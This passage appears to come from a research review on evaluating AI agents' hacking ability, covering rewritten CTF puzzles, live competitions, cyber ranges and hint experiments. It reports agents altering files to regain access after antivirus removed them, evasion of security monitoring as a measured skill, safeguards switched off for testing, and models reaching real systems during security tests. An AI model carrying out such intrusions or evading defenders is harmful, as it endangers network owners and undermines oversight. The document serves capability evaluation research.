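The researchers chose puzzles that four earlier models had solved reliably, because rewriting a puzzle that no model can solve would show nothing. Of the 38 suitable Python puzzles in Cybench and InterCode, 21 met this standard. They then dropped five with unusable code or reference solutions, leaving 16, all but two of them from InterCode.

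Nine models from 2025 attempted every version, and four of them did so again with a higher reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration was run five times per version, for 24,960 runs overall. In every run, the agent had a shell, Python, three chances to submit the flag and at most 200,000 tokens.

These are the average success rates:

| Inserted code | Original names | New names | Original names, obfuscated | New names, obfuscated |
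|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditions | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| Mixture of all four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Renaming alone lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, so the models evidently didn't depend on meaningful names in short programs. Inserting only one kind of code also did little harm, except when that code was loops. Added separately, the four kinds lowered the success rate by a total of 17 points, but mixing them lowered it by 34, even though the mixture contained fewer insertions of each kind.

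Renaming also mattered more in the mixture, where it lowered performance by another 8 points. This is probably because much of the inserted code has random names too, so renaming makes the real code look like the inserted code. With the original names, an agent can find the relevant part by searching for a sensible name such as "check_code".

Three of the 16 puzzles inflate the obfuscated scores because the agent only has to run the file, which works however unreadable the code is. Nearly every model solved every version of these three. If the models always solved them, they add 19 points to each average, and the success rate on the other 13 obfuscated puzzles was only about 5% to 12%. Under the same assumption, excluding the three puzzles lowers the score for the mixture with original names from 64% to about 56%.

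### Familiar puzzles or harder ones?

The drop from 98% to 64% could mean that the agents had relied on the familiar look of the puzzles, but the rewritten versions may also be harder. The reference solution shows that the old method still works, but its author already knew the answer, so it doesn't show whether the method is as easy to find as before.

The agents' behaviour suggests that difficulty explains much of the drop. They made 8,776 tool calls with the mixture, compared with 4,440 on the original puzzles. They used a text-search program 1,786 times to locate the relevant lines, which they had hardly needed to do before. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from running out of tokens and 1.1% from submitting wrong flags. In one run on an obfuscated puzzle, DeepSeek V3.2 quickly recognised that the file was compressed and wrote a script to unpack it, but the script failed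 because of a syntax error. The model then tried several other approaches, and by the time it had a working script, it had too few tokens left to finish.

Agents that run out of tokens on rewritten tasks may still have been relying on familiarity. An agent that recognised the original puzzle might have to work out the rewritten one, which also takes more tokens. Testing with a larger budget would show whether the agents could eventually solve the rewritten tasks, but not why they needed more tokens.

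*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, which draws on live events in the 2025–26 season, however, reports experienced players' impression that obfuscating a program spoils the puzzle for people but has little effect on AI agents. This impression comes from competitions rather than a controlled comparison, and it concerns compiled programs more than Python files. Teams can also spend far more than Honarvar and colleagues did, and one reportedly used about $8,000 of model credits at a single event. The scores below 30% may therefore reflect a 200,000-token limit and the models of 2025 more than the effect of obfuscation in general.

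The experiment provides some evidence that agents weren't just submitting flags they remembered. Rewriting a program doesn't change what it does or its flag, so an agent that remembered the flag could have submitted it for any version. Success on the 13 harder puzzles fell to between 5% and 12% under obfuscation, so this can't have happened often, unless agents tend to hold back flags they haven't found for themselves. It is harder to rule out that agents remembered a method, because the task description stays the same and a model might still recognise the puzzle from it. A score of 97% after renaming is therefore good evidence that the names didn't matter, but it doesn't show that the model had never seen the puzzle.

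Most of the puzzles were easy, so we can't tell how rewriting would affect a task at the limit of an agent's ability. Each percentage in the table comes from 1,040 attempts at only 16 puzzles, so the reported 90% interval for the mixture, 59% to 69%, may be too narrow for predicting scores on other puzzles.

Finally, these tasks are code puzzles, so only tests on networks can show whether the results carry over. Renaming variables is a little like giving a network new addresses, and adding redundant code is a little like adding hosts that lead nowhere. But an agent that copes with a cluttered file might still lose track of what it has learned about forty machines.

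### Puzzles without published solutions

Testers can use a puzzle whose solution isn't public instead of disguising an old one. For *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) took 30 web puzzles from a collection whose makers don't release official solutions. They solved all 30 by hand so they could check where an agent went wrong, and kept their solutions out of their public code.

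GPT-4.1 solved nine of the puzzles in a simple harness, and GPT-5 solved 19 in the same one. Two more elaborate harnesses, which added components to check each action and plan the attack, also reached 19 with GPT-5. So did Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, although it had one attempt per puzzle and the others had three. The harnesses differed more in reliability. The simple one solved 12 puzzles in all three attempts, and the one with both extra components solved 16.

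Holding back the official solutions makes it less likely that the models had memorised them. But the puzzles are public, and anyone who solves one can post an explanation. The test also had no matching set of puzzles with published solutions, so the score of 19 out of 30 doesn't measure how much contamination raises scores elsewhere.

### Live competitions

A live competition gives stronger protection. If the organisers have written new puzzles and nobody has posted a solution yet, a model can neither remember the answer nor look it up.

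If several agents enter a competition with separate accounts, though, they take up places in the rankings, and if they share one account, the first agent to solve a puzzle closes it for the others. Lee and colleagues designed CTFusion to avoid both problems by placing a server between the agents and the competition's website. Each agent sees only its own progress, and the server passes on only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so the human players see a single extra team.

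In July and August 2025, Lee and colleagues entered three models in five competitions, running each model in two harnesses. The agents had up to three attempts at each puzzle, with about $3 per attempt. The competition puzzles were newer than the models' training data. The old puzzles used for comparison came from NYU CTF Bench.

The gap between the two averages, 14.4% and 6.3%, held for every combination of model and harness. All six scored at least twice as high on the old puzzles:

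| Model | Harness | Old puzzles | Live puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |

The three models ranked in the same order on both sets when their scores were averaged over the two harnesses. Contamination may therefore distort comparisons between models less than it inflates their scores, though three models are too few to establish this.

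The live puzzles may still have been harder for every agent. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that the website CTFtime gives to competitions, which depend on participation, past results and community votes. The old competitions had an average weight of 31.6 and the live ones 39.6. The researchers call the two sets broadly comparable, but the difference suggests that the live puzzles were harder. Each weight describes a whole event, so it can't show whether a particular puzzle was difficult. CTFusion controls for memory and lookup but not for difficulty, and Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

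Human teams' results on the same puzzles are a better measure of difficulty, but still only a rough guide to what an agent will find hard. For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) organised a university competition with 17 newly written puzzles and ran autonomous agents on them alongside the human teams. On one cryptography puzzle, 51% of the human teams and 75% of the agents succeeded. In reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does, the human teams' success rate was about 10 points higher than the agents'. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the human players had an AI assistant.

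The best agent, a company's own system running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 puzzles and would have come second among the human teams. Agents can therefore score well on new puzzles, and the 6.3% in CTFusion is probably due to older models and harder competitions as well as the lack of published solutions. The agent in *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) finished first at another student competition in November 2025, with 215 points against 205 for the best human team.

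In the competition that Tang and colleagues ran, the same Claude model solved 11 puzzles with the Claude Code harness and three with the harness published with Cybench. They attribute such differences partly to tools. The weaker harnesses gave the model custom commands it may not have known, or a fixed set of tools that couldn't handle a puzzle requiring a back-and-forth exchange with a server. So even with new puzzles, a low score may come from the tools as much as from a failure to transfer.

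A new puzzle can also have a familiar solution. According to the study of live events, easy and medium cryptography puzzles are based on well-known attacks, and an agent mostly has to adapt one to the details. An agent in a live competition can't remember the particular puzzle, but it may still succeed by remembering the attack, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the Equifax network.

Live puzzles also stop being new after the event, when players post write-ups, so testers can't give them to next year's models under the same conditions. Even during the events, Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable error margins. Rewritten puzzles don't have this problem, because a tool can keep producing new versions.

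Testers could combine the two approaches to separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty. They would rewrite published puzzles and new ones of similar difficulty in the same way, and test the agents before anyone posts solutions to the new ones. Suppose rewriting lowers success on the published puzzles from 95% to 60%. If success on the new ones falls from 90% to 55%, also 35 points, familiarity with the published versions probably explains little of the drop. If it falls only to 80%, the extra 25 points lost on the published puzzles probably come from familiarity with their original form. Honarvar and colleagues rewrote only published puzzles, so their results don't show which of these is the case.

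## Tests in realistic networks new to the agent

An agent can't use a published solution to a newly written puzzle, but the puzzle is usually a single program or website. On a cyber range, the agent also has to work out which machines matter, since most are irrelevant. Researchers built several new ranges in 2026.

### What advance information changes

AgentCyberRange, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, has two parts. The first has 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were unpublished, and the researchers planted the other 36. The second has eight company-like networks with 156 internal hosts, of which 43 lie on an intended attack route and 113 are decoys.

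The researchers tested six combinations of model and harness. Every agent had the same Kali Linux tools with short instructions, and could take 150 steps per web application and 500 per network. GPT-5.5 with Codex came first, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal-network tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code came second, with 14.5% and 15.0%, but the 15.0% excludes 12 runs in which Claude refused to continue.

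These are averages over three attempts, and the results differed a lot between attempts. GPT-5.5 found 31 web vulnerabilities in total, or 28.2%, but it found 14 of them in only one attempt. On one internal network, it failed to break into a service with a standard attack program, but in another attempt it succeeded by writing its own attack on the same service. It could therefore manage without the standard program, but didn't do so reliably.

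The agents also repeated the tasks with more information:

| Hints | Web application | Internal network |
|---|---|---|
| None | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| Some | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the network |
| Most | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also the specific weaknesses, with details such as where to find leaked passwords |

With the most detailed hints, GPT-5.5 solved 33.0% of the web tasks and 46.3% of the internal-network tasks.

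On the web applications, telling agents which pages were vulnerable raised their success rates by up to 21.8 percentage points, depending on the agent. Also telling them the type of vulnerability helped less, and less consistently. So a large part of the difficulty was finding the right page. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the start page, but only 11% of those six away. The deeper vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so the hint results are better evidence, because they compare success on the same vulnerabilities.

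Execution was also a problem, since GPT-5.5 failed on two thirds of the web tasks even when it knew the page and the type of vulnerability. The step limit may explain some of these failures. One application has 16 vulnerabilities, so an agent that knows about all of them has fewer than ten steps for each.

On the internal networks, a map helped several agents only a little, while details of the specific weaknesses helped more. In the failures that Liu and colleagues examined, agents spent many steps on hosts that had no weakness. After taking over a machine, they also failed to search it properly for passwords and documents that would have given them access to the next one. Both are failures of discovery that a map doesn't prevent. Deng and colleagues' newer version of PentestGPT had the same trouble when given the same tools and step limit.

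### Vulnerabilities missing from the answer key

To score a web task, a program first checks that the attack had a real effect, such as reading a random string from the database. It then checks whether the attack used the page listed in the answer key. Without this second check, an agent could get credit for one vulnerability by exploiting another of the same type.

The check also rejects real vulnerabilities that aren't on the list. Some that the agents found were already public, and others were previously unknown, including one in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows. Liu and colleagues confirmed the unknown ones by hand and left all the unlisted vulnerabilities out of the main score.

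Scoring only listed vulnerabilities keeps the scores comparable, since every agent has the same 110 to find. But an agent that spends most of its 150 steps on a real, unlisted vulnerability scores lower than an agent that happens to find a listed one. The score therefore understates what the agents can find, perhaps by more for some agents than others. On the internal networks, the program checks for a marker on each host, so the score depends less on the exact route an agent takes.

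### Six months of progress

The AgentCyberRange scores were soon out of date. In September 2026, Irregular, a company that tests the attack skills of AI models, worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out in July. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
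| CyScenarioBench: long attacks in several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware with no planted vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

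Irregular's predictions of each challenge's difficulty are a poor guide to how often models solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "hard" but only 30% of those rated "medium". A tester who used such predictions to match a familiar network with an equally difficult new one could easily mistake a difference in difficulty for a generalisation gap.

Evasion, which means getting past security software or monitoring unnoticed, was the only skill that hardly improved. A range without defenders would therefore have made progress look more uniform than it was.

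Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack in an environment it hasn't seen. Irregular says the designers study real incidents to work out which decisions the attackers faced and what each step required. They then build new environments around those decisions, with simulated employees and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and keep everything private.

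Keeping the scenarios secret rules out memorized solutions, but it may not ensure that scores reflect reasoning and not memory, as Irregular says it does. The sequences of tactics come from real incidents, which a model may have read about in news stories and technical reports. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, and some of that success could come from recognizing a familiar kind of attack.

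Models have progressed at a similar pace on the AI Security Institute's ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step simulations, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Yet GPT-5.5 solved less than a third of the internal-network tasks in AgentCyberRange, so results can depend heavily on the choice of range.

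Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range so far, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it, with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. In December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

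### Does success on a new range prove transfer?

An agent that succeeds in every run on a new network has no generalisation gap there, because it couldn't have done better on a familiar one. But the network may have been less new to the agent than it seemed, and the agent may not do as well on another.

Zero Energy was new in some respects. The designers hadn't planted a route to the goal, so there was no official solution to memorize, and the models couldn't look anything up online. However, a realistic company network has to contain the kinds of software that companies use, and training text includes a lot about that software. The tactics may also be familiar, since an agent could combine well-known weaknesses in an unfamiliar layout, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a well-known flaw on the Equifax network.

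According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article about the test, both models treated the range as a research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. The institute hadn't seen this in its ranges before. This behavior is good evidence that the models weren't limited to attacks they remembered or tools they were used to. It doesn't show how much they depend on specific tools, because measuring that would require more runs on the same range with a different set of tools.

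GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, so its true success rate there, in this set-up, is probably above about 74%. Its rate on other networks could be quite different.

The set-up also made the task easier. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. The range had automatic security controls but no team watching for and responding to attacks. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively began as attackers who already had a foothold.

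The runs therefore provide little evidence about breaking in from outside. In the next version, the institute plans to test starting outside the network separately from starting with a foothold. If everything else stays the same, the comparison will show how much the extra access helps. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

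### Generating many networks

To find out how success varies between networks, testers need many more of them than they can build by hand. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, describe a system that builds company-like networks out of single vulnerable services, in three stages:

1. An agent attacks each service on its own and records what access the attack requires and what access it provides. This worked for 239 of 257 services.
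2. A program places three services in successive layers of a network. It combines them only if each successful attack provides the access that the next one requires.
3. Another agent, which has instructions for each of the three attacks, tries to carry out the whole sequence. The system keeps the network only if this agent succeeds.

The third stage confirms that the goal is reachable. In a sample of 200 candidates, 190 passed the checks on the environment, but the agent completed the attack on only 120. Some rejected networks are probably solvable, though, since a second model completed the attack on 12 of the 150 it tried.

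The full process produced 1,148 networks, which Jiang and colleagues call RangeBench. They contain 287 different attack sequences, each placed in four networks with about 7, 12, 31 or 50 visible hosts. The larger versions add only background machines, so comparing them isolates the effect of network size.

Four models attacked every network once. In these runs, they had a map and knew which services to attack, which public vulnerability each one had, and any passwords they needed:

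| Model | Success, 7 hosts | Success, 50 hosts | Typical tool calls, 7 and 50 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 50.2% | 104 and 177 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 36.0% | 110 and 189 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 30.6% | 114 and 198 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29.0% | 19.2% | 70 and 106 |

Every model lost about 10 percentage points, which is a third of Luna's successes and a sixth of Kimi's. The one-hour limit on each run may explain part of the loss, because a typical run by any of the first three models took about that long on the largest networks. However, Luna typically stopped after 35 minutes, so lack of time can't easily explain its loss.

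Jiang and colleagues also varied the hints, and their results resemble those from AgentCyberRange:

| Model | Entry point and goal only | With a map | With a map and details of the weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map added 2 to 5 points, while the details added 17 to 36. An unfamiliar layout therefore seems to be a fairly small part of these agents' difficulty. They mostly struggle to find out which machine has which weakness.

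But the details may help with execution as well as discovery. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model given the name of a public vulnerability can use whatever it learned about it in training. The vulnerabilities in RangeBench became public between 2010 and 2026, so testers could compare those made public before a model's training data ends with those made public after. If naming the vulnerability helped much less with the later ones, the model's familiarity with the older ones would be a likely reason.

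The researchers also emphasize how many attacks stall after the first success. Among runs that took over the first machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to reach the third. Yet all four models did better, on average, at the later steps than at the first, so these failures don't mean that the later steps were harder. Kimi, for example, took over the first machine in 73.8% of its runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%, so after the first machine it succeeded at each further step about 87% of the time.

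Selection probably explains some of this difference. A run in which the model refuses or gives up early usually fails at the first machine, so the runs that get further are the more promising ones. But the figures are no reason to think that these agents are especially bad at moving through a network, because failures add up over any long sequence of steps.

RangeBench still covers a narrow range of networks. Its 1,148 networks use five basic layouts and reuse 213 vulnerable services, and every attack passes through three layers in a straight line. But the system treats the layout and the services as separate parts, so testers could change one and keep the other fixed. For example, they could keep the layout and replace well-known services with obscure ones to see how much an agent's success depends on familiar software.

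### Networks that change during the attack

RangeBench's networks don't respond to the attacker. Dynamic ranges add a response, usually from a defending agent that changes the network during the attack. The attacking agent then can't rely on a map it made an hour earlier, and a sequence of steps that worked in one run may fail in the next.

AgentCyberRange includes some of these features. In some ranges, an agent plays the defender and reacts to signs of an attack, such as repeated failed logins. Some hosts restart regularly, so the attacker loses access unless it has arranged a way back in. When antivirus software removed the attacking agents' files, the agents could alter the files and regain access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which a real security team might have noticed.

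Liu and colleagues' main scores don't show how much the defences reduced the agents' success, because the defended ranges also differ from the undefended ones in layout and software. To measure that effect, testers would have to run the same range with the defences on and off. Rigaki and colleagues did this in NetSecGame, where the defender halved the GPT-4 agent's win rate.

The security company Alias Robotics compared the defensive performance of a leading cloud model with that of alias2-mini, a smaller model it designed to run on a customer's own machines. The company's paper, *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, reports that alias2-mini kept flags from attackers about as often as the larger model. It also finished its first round of security changes in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for the larger model.

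This is weak evidence because the company is promoting its own product. Speed is also useful only if the changes are good and ordinary users can still do their jobs, which QinetiQ checked in its trial.

### Evidence from real networks

Agents have already broken into some real networks, which are as unfamiliar to them as any test network. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as exposed passwords.

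These incidents show that an agent can get into a system that nobody set up for it to attack, sometimes without advanced techniques. But they don't give a success rate, because nobody counted the systems that agents tried and failed to enter. They also don't show that agents can handle well-protected networks, since exposed passwords are an easy way in.

Records of deliberate misuse have a similar limitation. Anthropic's record of 832 banned accounts can show which tactics people used its models for. A tactic may appear often because the model is good at it, because attackers preferred it, or because they chose targets where it worked. Nobody gave the same attacker different tools or moved the same attack to another network, so these explanations can't be separated using the records. The records are more useful for choosing what to test, because a tactic that is common in real attacks but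 missing from the ranges is an obvious one to add.
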